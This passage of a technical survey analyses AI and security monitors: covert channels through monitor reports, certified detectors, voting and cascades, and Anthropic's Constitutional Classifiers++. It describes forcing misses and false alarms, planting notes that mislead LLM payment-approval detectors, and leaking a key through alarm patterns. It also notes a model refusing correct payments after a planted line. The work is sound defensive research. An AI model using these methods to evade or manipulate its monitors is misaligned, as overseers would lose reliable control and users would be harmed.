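Lampson proposed letting the customer fix in advance everything the outside world can observe, including the bill. The system would enforce this by slowing the program down or adding meaningless activity. An operator could apply this to a monitor by making it take the same time over every request, which would hide how long it actually spent on each one. But the operator can't make blocking independent of the request without making the monitor useless. As a less demanding compromise, Lampson also suggested limiting the channel's capacity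 and accepting the remaining leak.

The operator can limit how much information the monitor's output carries by reporting less detail. Merging eight possible answers into two lowers the maximum from 3 bits per item to 1. Removing probabilities can matter more, because a probability rounded to two decimal places has 101 possible values and can carry up to 6.7 bits. The operator can keep the full report internally, but users whose items the monitor blocks then learn less about the reason and find it harder to contest the decision.

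A fixed delay makes the message arrive later but doesn't shorten it. Combining reports works much better. If a monitor checks 1,000 items a day from the sender in the yes/no example, individual reports can carry about 720 bits. A daily count of alarms has only 1,001 possible values, so it carries less than 10 bits. But outsiders then can't respond to a particular alarm. Blocking also usually has to happen immediately, and anyone who can see which items are blocked can still read the message.

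Adding random noise to a monitor's reports limits the messages they can carry, but it also makes the monitor less accurate. Reversing 10% of the yes/no monitor's reports at random lowers the capacity from 0.72 to 0.41 bits per item. It also raises the false positive rate from 1% to about 11%, and the monitor loses 10% of its correct alarms while gaining a few by chance. Compressing images before classification adds noise less arbitrarily. In 2021 experiments by Ghamizi and colleagues, heavy compression changed 23 to 37% of the labels on average, though a sender who expected it could prepare for it.

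Restricting access to the logs is usually a better choice, because it keeps the receiver from reading the labels there without making any decision less accurate. But it also prevents outside auditors and researchers from checking the monitor, and it doesn't stop messages sent through visible actions.

Operators can also look for accounts whose harmless items trigger unusually many alarms. At full capacity, the sender in the yes/no example triggers an alarm on 42% of items, compared with 1% for an ordinary user. If the sender kept the alarm rate to 2%, the capacity would fall to about 0.056 bits per item, and sending the encryption key would take about 2,300 items instead of 180. The sender could spread the items over many accounts, but the receiver would have to know which accounts to watch.

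## Detectors with proven guarantees, and which errors the proofs cover

Measured attack success rates are only lower bounds, but a proof can give an upper bound. For some detectors, researchers have proved that no change of a certain kind can alter the report, no matter how long the attacker searches or how much they know about the detector.

Each proof covers only certain input changes and errors. A one-sided guarantee rules out either forced misses or forced alarms, and a two-sided guarantee rules out both. The best-known guarantees for malware scanners and prompt filters cover only misses, because their designers saw little reason for anyone to force an alarm.

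### Malware detectors whose score can only rise

Malware authors often evade detection by leaving the malicious code in place and padding the file with material typical of legitimate software until the harmless signs outweigh the harmful ones. A monotonic detector defeats this because nothing an attacker adds can lower the score it gives the file.

Incer, Theodorides and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarially Robust Malware Detection Using Monotonic Classification*, describe each program by yes/no features, such as whether it imports a certain library or deletes a certain file. Write $x \leq x'$ if $x'$ has every feature that $x$ has, and possibly more. A detector $f$ that returns 1 for malware and 0 otherwise is monotonic if

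$$x \leq x' \implies f(x) \leq f(x')$$

If the detector flags $x$, then $f(x) = 1$, so $f(x') = 1$ too. That is the whole proof.

Most of the work is choosing features that attackers can add but not easily remove. Ransomware has to read and write the victim's files, so its author can add file operations but can't easily avoid them. Some features have to be inverted. Malware authors can remove Microsoft's signature from a program but can't easily obtain one, so the feature is the absence of the signature. Incer and colleagues dropped features that attackers can both add and remove, such as the network addresses a program contacts, and kept all or part of 8 of the 13 original feature categories.

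These choices rest on judgement, and the proof is only as reliable as they are. Microsoft points out that evading a monotonic model requires removing malicious features, which a determined malware author might manage by rewriting the program. *Certifiably robust malware detectors by design* (2025) warns that some common ways of describing files, such as histograms, are not usually monotonic. For example, padding a file lowers a feature that records what share of the file is encrypted. But the paper also proves that every robust classifier can be expressed as a monotonic one after suitable processing of its features, so the idea applies more widely than it first appears.

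#### What the guarantee costs

On more than a million programs, the monotonic detector caught 61.9% of malware with a false positive rate of 1.0%, while an ordinary detector caught 74.6% with a false positive rate of 0.9%. Incer and colleagues call this difference the "cost of security". Some of the difference comes from the dropped features, which the ordinary detector could still use. The rest comes from the monotonic rule, because a detector that follows it can't count signs of legitimate software in a program's favour.

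In *More Is Never Less*, Herzog, McFadden and Cavallaro (2026) measured this drawback on 224,965 Android apps. Their attacks added up to 100 fragments of code from harmless apps to each malicious one. The strongest attack, which used full knowledge of the detector, hid 64% of the previously detected malware from one non-monotonic detector and at least 95% from each of the others. It hid none from the monotonic detectors. The table gives each detector's F1 score without an attack. F1 runs from 0 to 100 and is high only if a detector catches most malware and most of its alarms are correct.

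| Type of detector | F1, ordinary version | F1, monotonic version |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | 30.5 | 23.6 |
| Decision trees | 38.1 | 23.9 |
| Standard neural network | 37.5 | 13.1 |
| Design by Herzog and colleagues | 48.1 | 38.4 |

The design in the last row computes 200 values for each feature separately, keeps the highest of each across the app, and adds these up using weights that can't be negative. An extra feature can't lower any of the maximums, so it can't lower the weighted sum. The monotonic version, called MalSets, scored higher than ten of the twelve existing detectors in the comparison, most of which have no such guarantee. Its F1 score is still about a fifth lower than that of the same design without the constraint.

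#### Why forced alarms are easy

Monotonicity gives no protection to harmless files, and it can even guarantee that an attack on them works. Suppose an attacker copies a set of features $o$ that the detector would flag by themselves, perhaps from known malware, and adds them to a harmless file with features $S$. The new file has every feature in $o$, so

$$f(S \cup o) \geq f(o) = 1$$

The detector has to flag the file, which can remain harmless because the attacker can import libraries without using them and add code that never runs. Scanner B, the blacklist scanner described earlier, flags any file containing a listed string. It is a very simple monotonic detector and has the same weakness.

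The attacker must be able to alter a file that belongs to someone else, or get the victim to use an altered copy. Incer and colleagues excluded the attack because they saw "less incentive" for it. Herzog and colleagues raise the related danger that harmless apps with added malicious features could corrupt a detector's retraining data.

### Deleting words and checking again

*Certifying LLM Safety against Adversarial Prompting* (Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues, 2023) proposes a procedure called erase-and-check for detecting harmful prompts to language models. It uses an existing filter $h$, which labels a prompt harmful (1) or harmless (0). The procedure deletes up to $d$ tokens (words or pieces of words) from the prompt in every permitted way and runs the filter on the original and all the shortened versions. If the filter labels any of them harmful, the procedure flags the prompt.

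The permitted deletions depend on the attack that the operator wants to stop:

- Suffix: the attacker adds text at the end, so the procedure deletes only from the end.
- Insertion: the attacker adds one block of text anywhere, so the procedure deletes every possible block.
- Infusion: the attacker scatters tokens through the prompt, so the procedure deletes every possible combination of tokens.

To prove the guarantee, let $P$ be a harmful prompt that the filter flags, so $h(P) = 1$. The attacker adds at most $d$ tokens in the permitted way to make $P'$. One of the deletions that erase-and-check tries removes exactly those tokens and leaves $P$. The filter flags $P$, so erase-and-check flags $P'$.

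The proof makes no assumption about what the added tokens are or how the attacker found them. An operator can measure the share of harmful prompts it protects by running the filter on unaltered ones. A filter based on the language model Llama 2 flagged 92% of 520 harmful prompts. DistilBERT, a much smaller model that Kumar and colleagues trained for the task, flagged all 120 in its test. The guarantee doesn't cover harmful prompts that the filter misses or prompts that an attacker rewords instead of extending.

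Running time limits how large $d$ can be. Deleting up to 20 tokens from the end gives only 21 versions to check, but a 20-token prompt has 60,460 versions with up to six tokens deleted anywhere. In infusion mode with $d = 6$, the DistilBERT detector took 28 seconds per prompt. Kumar and colleagues also checked a random 30% of the versions with tokens deleted from the end. This caught more than 90% of the attacks they generated, but it has no guarantee.

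#### What happens to harmless prompts

Checking more versions of a prompt raises the chance of a false alarm. Kumar and colleagues reduced this problem by telling Llama 2 to pass requests that were too short or incomplete, and by training DistilBERT on shortened harmless prompts. With up to 20 tokens deleted from the end, the Llama 2 and DistilBERT detectors correctly passed 97% and 98% of harmless prompts, respectively. But ChatGPT wrote these prompts on topics like Halloween traditions and Marie Curie. Harmless requests closer to dangerous subjects would probably set off more false alarms.

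These figures were also measured on unaltered prompts. Kumar and colleagues do not certify that a harmless prompt will still be classified as harmless after an attack, because they say such an attack "makes little sense in practice". That is true when people attack their own prompts, but not when an attacker plants text in someone else's prompt template.

For example, suppose tokens are whole words and $d = 1$. Someone asks "How do I build a shelter?" and an attacker inserts one word to make it "How do I build a bomb shelter?". A sensible filter passes both questions. Erase-and-check also runs the filter on the version without "shelter", which is "How do I build a bomb?". The filter flags that version, so the attacker has forced an alarm that the filter alone would not have raised.

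#### Reversing the rule

Suppose the procedure flags a prompt only if the filter flags every version. Let $Q$ be a harmless prompt that the filter passes, and let the attacker add up to $d$ tokens. One of the versions is $Q$, which the filter passes, so the procedure passes the altered prompt. The attacker can no longer force an alarm within this limit.

The reversed rule removes the protection against harmful prompts. Deleting "bomb" from "How do I build a bomb?" leaves a version that the filter passes, so the rule misses the original question even with no attacker. Short prompts are usually harmful because of one or two words, so this rule is a poor safety monitor by itself.

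### When a two-sided guarantee is possible

No detector can rule out both false alarms and missed detections for every question altered by one added word. "How do I build a bomb shelter?" is one word longer than the harmless "How do I build a shelter?" and one word longer than the harmful "How do I build a bomb?", so the detector would have to pass it as an altered version of the first and flag it as an altered version of the second.

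Any two-sided guarantee is possible only if attackers can't make a harmful item and a harmless item look the same to the detector. If attackers can add unlimited features, they can give a malicious program with features $S$ and an ordinary program with features $T$ the same combined set, $S \cup T$. A detector that sees only those features must report the same result for both, so it is wrong about one of them. Monotonic detectors resist unlimited additions by always raising an alarm in such cases.

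Both guarantees can hold if the attacker is limited more tightly. Kumar and colleagues consider a third rule for suffixes, which flags a prompt if the filter flags most of its versions. With $d = 20$ there are 21 versions. If the attacker adds 10 tokens, 10 of the versions contain some of the added text, and the other 11 are the original prompt or a shortened form of it. If the filter labels all 11 correctly, they form a majority and the attacker can't change the outcome, whether the correct label is "harmful" or "harmless".

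Kumar and colleagues prove that the majority rule can't protect a harmful prompt against a suffix longer than $d/2$, a shorter limit than the original rule's. It also certified a much smaller share of harmful prompts, because the filter has to classify a prompt as harmful even with up to 10 tokens removed, and the harmful prompts averaged only about 16 tokens.

### Randomized smoothing

*Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) gives a two-sided guarantee for inputs made of numbers, such as the brightness values of an image. Its smoothed classifier adds random noise to each of many copies of the input, runs an ordinary classifier on them and returns the most common answer.

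The noise follows a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$. Let $p_A$ be the probability of the most common answer on noisy copies, and $p_B$ the probability of the runner-up. The answer can't change as long as the attacker moves the input by less than

$$R = \frac{\sigma}{2}\left(\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - \Phi^{-1}(p_B)\right)$$

Here $\Phi^{-1}$ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations, so $\Phi^{-1}(0.5) = 0$ and $\Phi^{-1}(0.99) \approx 2.33$. Distance is the square root of the sum of the squared changes in brightness, which runs from 0 to 1. If $\sigma = 0.5$ and the two most common answers have probabilities of 99% and 1%, then $R \approx 1.16$.

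The guarantee works because a small change to the input barely changes the collection of noisy copies. Cohen and colleagues show that, in the worst case, moving the input by a distance $r$ lowers the probability of the top answer from $p_A$ to

$$\Phi\left(\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - \frac{r}{\sigma}\right)$$

In the example, a change of size 0.5 can lower the probability from 99% to no less than about 91%. With two possible answers, the smoothed classifier keeps its answer until this probability falls to 50%, which takes a change of size at least $r = \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p_A)$. Cohen and colleagues also prove that nobody can guarantee a larger radius from these probabilities alone.

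The formula doesn't depend on which answer is the top one, so it protects "harmful" and "harmless" equally. Within the radius, the reachable set contains only the original answer, even when there are more than two possible answers. That answer may still be wrong, since the proof shows only that it stays the same.

#### How small the changes have to be

A change of size 1.0 could alter one brightness value by the full 255 steps, or 1,000 values by 8 steps each. Shi and colleagues fooled AI image guards with altered photos in which every pixel could change by 8 steps. On a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, that can add up to a distance of about 12, roughly ten times the radius in the example. A guarantee with the example's radius would therefore not have stopped this attack, even though people could hardly see the changes.

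Early results covered only small radii. In 2019, Cohen and colleagues guaranteed a correct answer for 49% of ImageNet test images at a radius of 0.5, and for 12% at a radius of 3.0. These figures are a poor guide to what smoothing could do for a monitor today, because they are old and ImageNet has 1,000 classes instead of a monitor's two. But the guarantees still cover only limited changes. Herzog and colleagues note in their 2026 paper that smoothing-based guarantees for malware cover edits to a file's raw bytes only up to a bounded size. Padding a file with megabytes of harmless material exceeds any such bound.

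#### Forcing the classifier to abstain

The operator has to estimate the probabilities from a limited number of noisy copies. If the top answer doesn't lead by enough, the procedure abstains, meaning it gives no answer. Cohen and colleagues point out that an attacker can exploit this with a change slightly smaller than the radius, which leaves the top answer with just over half the probability. The procedure then usually abstains, even though the true smoothed answer is unchanged.

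Abstaining is another report that an attacker can get from a safety monitor. The system must then let the item through, block it or refer it elsewhere, as when malware makes an AI scanner refuse to read it. If the system lets a harmful item through, the attacker has forced a miss despite the proof. Cohen and colleagues suggest certifying a smaller radius within which the top answer keeps a clear lead, which would close this gap, though the guarantee would cover less.

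### Limiting the rate of false alarms

Conformal calibration guarantees a limit on how often a detector flags harmless items on average, but the guarantee doesn't apply to any single item. Operators who plan staffing around the number of alerts may find this more useful than protection for individual items.

*ConformalGuard* (Bista, Jadhav and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a company that receives 50,000 emails a day, 1% of them phishing. If the detector has a false positive rate of 1%, analysts receive about 500 false alarms a day. If the rate is actually 1.5%, they receive about 750. If the detector catches 90% of the phishing in both cases, the share of alarms that are real falls from about 48% to 38%. Choosing a threshold from test data can easily produce an error of half a percentage point.

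The conformal method needs a set of $n$ emails that people have confirmed as harmless and that played no part in building the detector. For a new email $x$ with score $s(x)$, it counts how many calibration scores $s_i$ are at least as high:

$$p(x) = \frac{1 + \#\{i : s_i \geq s(x)\}}{n+1}$$

The system flags the email if $p(x) \leq \alpha$, where $\alpha$ is the highest false positive rate the operator will accept. With $n = 999$ and $\alpha = 0.01$, the system flags an email only if it ranks in the top 10 of 1,000 emails, made up of the 999 calibration emails and the new one. If the new email is harmless and comes from the same source as the calibration emails, it is equally likely to have any rank, so its chance of being in the top 10 is 1%. Ties can only lower that chance, and the argument holds however good or bad the detector is.

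Bista and colleagues compared the conformal method with ordinary thresholds on public email collections. With a target false positive rate of 1%, Claude Sonnet 4, an older model, had an actual rate of 4.0% with an ordinary threshold and 0.8% with the conformal method. The share of unwanted email it caught fell from 93.8% to 87.5%. With GPT-4o the share fell from 88.7% to 56.4%, which Bista and colleagues consider too low to use. GPT-4o gave only ten different scores, so no threshold was close to the 1% target and the method had to choose a much stricter one. The guarantee does not cover misses, so a detector that never flags anything satisfies it.

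#### Ordinary changes in the data

The proof requires new harmless emails to resemble the calibration set. When Bista and colleagues calibrated one detector on emails from Enron and tested it on another public collection, its false positive rate was 2.1% instead of 1%. If the two distributions differ by a fraction $\varepsilon$, the bound becomes $\alpha + \varepsilon$, but operators rarely know $\varepsilon$.

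Automatic correction is unreliable. Leong (2026) tested a method that gives more weight to the calibration examples most similar to the new data, in *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers*. For three of four classifiers, the weight estimator told old and new data apart perfectly and gave every calibration example the same minimum weight, so the method stopped adapting, without warning. Simplifying the classifiers' internal description of each text helped with changes over time, but Leong did not test whether it restored the protection for other kinds of change.

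#### Deliberate changes

An altered email breaks the assumption that every rank is equally likely, because the attacker chooses it for its high score. If the attacker alters 1,000 of the 49,500 harmless emails in the example and 90% of the altered ones set off an alarm, those emails produce 900 false alarms and the other 48,500 produce about 485. The false positive rate rises from 1% to 2.8%.

An attacker with a narrower aim would barely affect the average. Forcing alarms on 20 emails from one competitor adds only 0.04 percentage points to the company's false positive rate, so the rate could stay within its target even though the competitor would lose every message. A limit on the average rate therefore gives little protection against framing or against blocking a chosen sender.

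Altered emails can also get into the calibration set. Suppose 10 of the 999 calibration emails score at least as high as any email the detector will later see. Every new email then ranks 11th or lower, and the system never flags anything. Bista and colleagues list emails cleared by analysts as a possible source of calibration data. An attacker could make harmless emails trigger alarms and wait for analysts to clear them. Once those emails are in the calibration set, their high scores could cause the detector to miss later attacks. Bista and colleagues acknowledge that corrupting the calibration set threatens the guarantee, but they did not test such an attack.

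### The four designs compared

To fully control a yes/no monitor as a whole, an attacker must be able to cause both false positives and false negatives, so a guarantee against either error rules out full control. If the monitor has more than two possible reports, an attacker who can never make it report "pass" may still be able to choose which of the other reports it gives.

The table applies to items that the detector, or the filter it relies on, judged correctly before the attack.

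| Design | Changes covered | Forced misses | Forced alarms | Full control of a yes/no monitor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monotonic detector | any number of added features | ruled out | not covered, and often easy | ruled out |
| Erase-and-check, flag if any version is flagged | up to $d$ added tokens | ruled out | not covered | ruled out |
| Erase-and-check, flag only if every version is flagged | up to $d$ added tokens | not covered | ruled out | ruled out |
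| Randomized smoothing | numerical changes smaller than $R$ | ruled out, unless abstaining counts as a pass | ruled out, unless abstaining counts as an alarm | ruled out, with the same exceptions |
| Conformal calibration | none | not covered | not covered; limits only the average rate on unaltered items | not covered |

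## Combining detectors: voting and two-stage screening

A proof usually covers one detector and often only one kind of error. An operator can also use several detectors, so that fooling one isn't enough. The detectors can vote on every item, or one that uses little compute can screen everything and send suspicious items to a better one. How much this helps depends on which error the attacker wants to cause and on whether the detectors share weaknesses.

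### How many detectors an attacker has to corrupt

Suppose $n$ detectors each flag or pass an item, and the combined monitor raises an alarm when at least $k$ of them flag it. A detector is corrupted if the attacker can choose its report on that item, and we assume that all the others classify the item correctly.

If the item is harmless, every uncorrupted detector passes it. Only corrupted detectors can supply flags, so a forced alarm takes $k$ of them. If the item is harmful, every uncorrupted detector flags it. An attacker who has corrupted $c$ detectors still faces $n - c$ flags, and forces a miss only if that number is below $k$:

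$$n - c < k \iff c \geq n - k + 1$$

The two costs always have the same sum:

$$k + (n - k + 1) = n + 1$$

Changing $k$ therefore makes one error harder to force and the other easier. Adding a detector raises the total by one, which the operator can spend on either error. With three detectors, the attacker needs to corrupt:

| Rule | For a forced alarm | For a forced miss | For the cheaper of the two | For both |
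|---|---|---|---|---|
| $k = 1$, any flag is enough | 1 | 3 | 1 | 3 |
| $k = 2$, majority | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| $k = 3$, all must flag | 3 | 1 | 1 | 3 |

Under the majority rule, an attacker must corrupt at least two of the three detectors to force alarms or misses at will, more than under either other rule. But those two are enough to control the whole monitor, because they outvote the third in either direction. With $k = 1$ or $k = 3$, control in both directions takes all three detectors, but corrupting just one is enough to force alarms at will ($k = 1$) or misses at will ($k = 3$). An operator who fears both errors about equally should choose the majority rule. One who can't tolerate a miss might still prefer $k = 1$ and accept the risk of alarm flooding.

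Sometimes an attacker can push a detector in only one direction, for example because a proof rules out forced misses. Zanolini (2026), in *Correlated Failures of AI Approval Monitors*, gives a condition that covers these cases. Let $a$ be the number of detectors that the attacker can only make pass harmful items, $r$ the number they can only make flag harmless ones, and $b$ the number they can push either way. Some value of $k$ resists both errors if

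$$n \geq a + r + 2b + 1$$

Each detector that the attacker fully controls adds two to the number of detectors needed, so tolerating one takes three detectors. Two are enough if the compromised detector can fail only in a single known direction.

Real detectors also make mistakes without an attacker. If three detectors each miss 20% of harmful items and flag 1% of harmless ones, and their mistakes are independent, the combined rates are:

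| Rule | Harmful items missed | Harmless items flagged |
|---|---|---|
| $k = 1$ | 0.8% | 3.0% |
| $k = 2$ | 10.4% | 0.03% |
| $k = 3$ | 48.8% | 0.0001% |

On 38% of harmful items, exactly one of the three detectors misses the harm without any attack, so an attacker trying to beat the majority vote has to corrupt only one more detector instead of two.

Malware researchers have used this kind of voting for years through VirusTotal, a service that runs each file through dozens of antivirus engines. *Measuring and Modeling the Label Dynamics of Online Anti-Malware Engines*, by Zhu, Shi and colleagues, surveyed 115 papers that relied on VirusTotal. Fifty counted a file as malware if a single engine flagged it, and only four set the threshold at half the engines. With the study's 65 engines and a threshold of one, an attacker must fool all 65 to hide malware but only one to get a harmless file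 counted as malware.

Fooling a single engine may take little effort. Zhu and colleagues scrambled two harmless programs, a text editor and a sorting routine, with tools that legitimate developers also use to protect their code. Some engines flag such files without analysing them in depth. When the test included the scrambled files, it was hard to find a voting threshold that kept more than 90% of alarms correct and still caught more than half of the malware. For ordinary harmless files, thresholds between 2 and 15 worked well.

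### When one alteration fools several detectors

The count holds only if the attacker needs separate effort to corrupt each detector. If one altered item fools five detectors, the attacker gains five votes with the effort of corrupting one. Three copies of the same model reading the same document should therefore be counted as one detector.

Language models make many of the same mistakes even without an attacker. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that pairs of models often give the same wrong answer, and do so more often if they share a developer or architecture or if both are accurate. Choosing the best models from several companies therefore provides less variety than it seems to. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models was right 84.3% of the time, while the best single model was right 90.5% of the time. For 98.4%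 of the questions, at least one model was right, but the models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. Zhu and colleagues also found groups of antivirus engines whose reports were so strongly correlated that the engines should not count as separate votes.

#### Twelve detectors checking payments

Zanolini measured how shared weaknesses affect a vote under attack. An AI agent proposed to pay a supplier, and twelve detectors checked the payment. Each detector paired one of four small language models with one of three records: the invoice email, the company's own vendor record or the supplier's web portal. All twelve also read a short justification written by the agent. Approving a fraudulent payment counted as a miss, and blocking a correct one counted as a false alarm.

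The two errors spread differently across the detectors. A forged record reliably fooled only the four detectors that read it. A note in the justification telling the detectors not to pay could fool any model that tended to obey such notes, whichever record it read. The most effective notes fooled eight to ten of the twelve detectors.

No threshold works against both the forged record and the notes. Suppose the system blocks a payment when at least $k$ detectors flag it. With a forged record, eight detectors still flag a fraudulent payment, so blocking it requires $k \leq 8$. The notes cause at least eight detectors to flag a correct payment, so letting it through requires $k \geq 9$.

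Zanolini proposes counting records instead of votes. The system approves a payment if the detectors that approve it have read at least two different records between them. A single forged record can't satisfy this rule, and a correct payment needs only two approvals, from detectors that read different records. Zanolini tuned the adjustable rules to approve very few frauds. The rules compared as follows on new payments, most of them under attack.

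| Rule for approving a payment | Correct payments blocked |
|---|---|
| Majority of detectors approve | 57.1% |
| Best fixed number of approvals | 33.2% |
| Best weighted vote | 7.4% |
| Approvers have read at least two records | 0.9% |

The two-record rule and the weighted vote each approved about 0.1% of frauds.

One note did defeat the two-record rule. With that note present, only two detectors approved a correct payment, and both read the invoice. A forged invoice could produce the same two approvals for a fraudulent payment, so no rule based on these twelve reports could have judged both payments correctly. A thirteenth detector solved the problem. It was an ordinary program that compared the payment with the vendor record, and no note could change its output. One such program would have made little difference in a majority vote.

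The stronger models, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, ignored every planted note, so forging one record corrupted only the detector that read it. A two-of-three rule then approved no frauds and blocked no correct payments, while requiring all three to approve blocked 31% of correct payments, much as the count for $n = 3$ predicts. However, the attacks were written for the small models. A separate search aimed at Opus cost only about $76, and a determined attacker might spend far more.

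A line in the invoice email could also force an alarm from Opus without giving an instruction. Opus refused 30% of correct payments when the line looked like a trace of tampering. Only detectors that read the email can react to the line, so a rule that needs two of the three records would still approve the payment.

This approach needs independent records to check against, and Zanolini tested it only on made-up payments. A guard model that judges a conversation has no second record of what the user meant. Its operator can still use different kinds of detectors, or give each detector the conversation in a different form.

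### Screening in two stages

Running several good detectors on everything is expensive. *Escalate or Close* (2026) estimates that checking ten million web requests a day would cost about $93,000 a year with the decision model JEV and $614,000 with its competitor clef. A cascade reduces this cost by running a cheap detector on everything and a better one only on what the cheap one flags.

If an alarm requires both stages to flag an item, the cascade is a vote with $n = 2$ and $k = 2$. An attacker has to fool both stages to force an alarm but only one to force a miss. When nobody is attacking the detectors and the stages make independent mistakes, their catch rates multiply and so do their false-alarm rates, as *Agentic Security* (2026) explains. Suppose the cheap stage catches 95% of harmful items and flags 5% of harmless ones, and the better stage catches 95% and flags 1%. Together they catch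 about 90% of harmful items and flag 0.05% of harmless ones.

That low false positive rate depends heavily on the two stages making independent errors. If the better stage automatically repeats half of the cheap stage's false alarms, the cascade flags about 2.5% of harmless items, fifty times as many as with independent errors. *Agentic Security* recommends a second stage that comes from a different provider, looks at different evidence, or is a fixed rule about something the first stage can't be tricked into ignoring.

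The second stage can only catch attacks that the first stage passes to it. In *Escalate or Close*, JEV alone caught 99% of path traversal attacks, which are web requests for files outside the permitted folder. When a simple statistical model trained without examples of these attacks chose which 20% of traffic JEV would check, the cascade caught 19%. With a small language model as the first stage, it caught 79%. The best first stage was a set of rules that looked for unusual requests and had not learned from any attacks. With these rules, the cascade caught 97% of path traversal attacks but only 73% of a set of recent exploits, of which JEV alone caught 98%.

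An attacker can also make the cheap first stage send too much to the expensive second stage. In *When Efficiency Backfires*, Sun, Chen and Li (2026) used such attacks to raise the cost of question-answering cascades by up to 148.9%. They compare the effect of these attacks at scale to denial of service.

### Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers++

Anthropic uses a cascade to stop its Claude models from helping with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes the cascade's design and tests.

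The previous version had one classifier for what users wrote and another for what Claude replied. These could miss attacks in which neither side looked harmful alone. For example, a reply may use an innocent word for something dangerous, and only the question shows what the word stands for. The new classifiers read the reply together with the conversation that led to it. Anthropic reports that this change cut successful attacks by more than half but raised computing costs by 50%, so it then turned to a cascade.

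#### How the two stages combine

The first stage is a linear probe, a weighted sum of the activations that Claude computes anyway. By one estimate in the paper, a probe on a mid-sized model needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, compared with 8 billion for a small separate classifier. The probe produces a score at every token, and the system averages recent scores so that one odd word can't set off an alarm.

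If the probe's score passes a threshold, the exchange goes to a separate classifier built from Claude Haiku 4.5. The system then combines both scores:

$$z_{\text{final}} = 0.55\,z_{\text{probe}} + 0.45\,z_{\text{classifier}}$$

The probe complements the classifier because it works from different evidence. On a set of attempted jailbreaks, Cunningham and colleagues found that the probe's scores were less closely related to a separate classifier's than two separate classifiers' scores were to each other. Pairing the probe with a classifier also stopped more attacks than pairing two classifiers. This is good evidence that the probe and classifier tend to differ in which attacks they can be forced to miss, but it doesn't show that they would resist forced alarms independently. In Zanolini's experiment, the detectors that missed attacks together were very different from those that raised false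 alarms together.

Google's *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) studies a similar arrangement, in which a probe scores each case first and a more expensive language model checks those with scores between two thresholds.

#### What forcing the probe alone achieves

Anthropic points out that the first stage can tolerate many false alarms because it passes exchanges on for a closer look instead of refusing them. An attacker who forces only the probe to fire therefore adds work for the classifier but doesn't automatically block anyone. In normal use, about 5.5% of traffic reaches the classifier. If an attacker forced the probe to fire on one exchange in ten, that share would rise to about 15%, nearly three times the usual load. If every exchange reached the classifier, the load would be 18 times the usual level.

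The attacker may gain more than that, because the probe's score also counts towards the final decision. Scores are log-odds, so 0 means a 50% chance of harm. Suppose the system blocks an exchange when the final score is above 0, and the classifier gives a harmless exchange a score of −4, or about a 2% chance of harm. A probe score above 3.3, or about 96%, would then block the exchange, whereas a strict two-vote rule would let it through.

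The probe can also cause a miss by itself, since an exchange it scores low never reaches the classifier. An attacker who could set the probe's score freely might therefore be able to cause both misses and false alarms without manipulating the classifier. The weighted score is still a reasonable choice if attackers mainly want misses, because they have to keep the combined score low on escalated exchanges.

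Anthropic argues that internal activations are much harder to manipulate than a model's output. That may be true for attackers who want to lower the probe's score, but raising it could be easier. The open models that Kowalski and colleagues tested could strengthen a concept's activations on request, and text planted in a document might similarly raise the score of a probe for weapons content. Cunningham and colleagues also found that the probe flagged harmless scientific requests more often than the separate classifiers did. Neither result shows that planted text can raise the score enough to block an exchange.

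#### What the evaluation measured

Anthropic paid outside testers up to $35,000 to find universal jailbreaks, single strategies that get Claude to answer many forbidden questions. The testers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the final system and made about 198,000 attempts. None of them got answers to all eight target questions that were at least half as detailed as an unprotected model's. One attempt met the paper's lower threshold for a high-risk vulnerability by succeeding on more than five of the eight questions.

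To measure refusals, Cunningham and colleagues ran the system on a month of real Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic from December 2025. It flagged 0.05% of queries, or 500 in a million. It also cost about 40 times less to run than a single classifier reading every exchange. They compared four designs:

| Design | Computing cost (previous version = 100) | High-risk vulnerabilities per 1,000 test queries | Real queries refused |
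|---|---|---|---|
| Previous version, separate classifiers | 100 | 0.0187 | 0.073% |
| One classifier reading the whole exchange | 150 | 0.0089 | 0.038% |
| Cascade of two classifiers | 27.8 | 0.0088 | 0.036% |
| Final system, probe then classifier | 3.5 | 0.0051 | 0.050% |

The final system clearly saves compute, but its gain in security over the two middle designs is less certain because its rate is based on a single vulnerability. It also refused slightly more real queries than either of them. Anthropic's summary describes an 87% drop in refusals, but this compares 0.05% with the 0.38% increase that *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reported for a different sample of conversations. Compared with the 0.073% in the table, the drop is about a third.

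The attack tests covered only misses. Testers were paid for getting forbidden answers out of Claude, and the paper reports no attempt to make the system block someone else's harmless exchange. The 0.05% refusal rate comes from ordinary traffic, so it doesn't measure how easily an attacker could force a false alarm. Anthropic's system may resist such attacks well, since attackers can't download its probe or classifier as they could the image guards that Shi and colleagues fooled, but the published tests don't measure this.

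The 0.05% figure also shouldn't be applied to Anthropic's later models. According to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), the company launched Claude Fable 5 with almost all biology questions blocked because it feared misuse more than false alarms. An August update reduced these interventions by about 85%. In Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026), the founder of a company that routes requests between models says the interventions were one reason his users wanted to rely less on Claude. An alarm on Fable 5 sends the question to Claude Opus 5, a less capable model, so a forced alarm would usually give the victim a worse answer rather than no answer.
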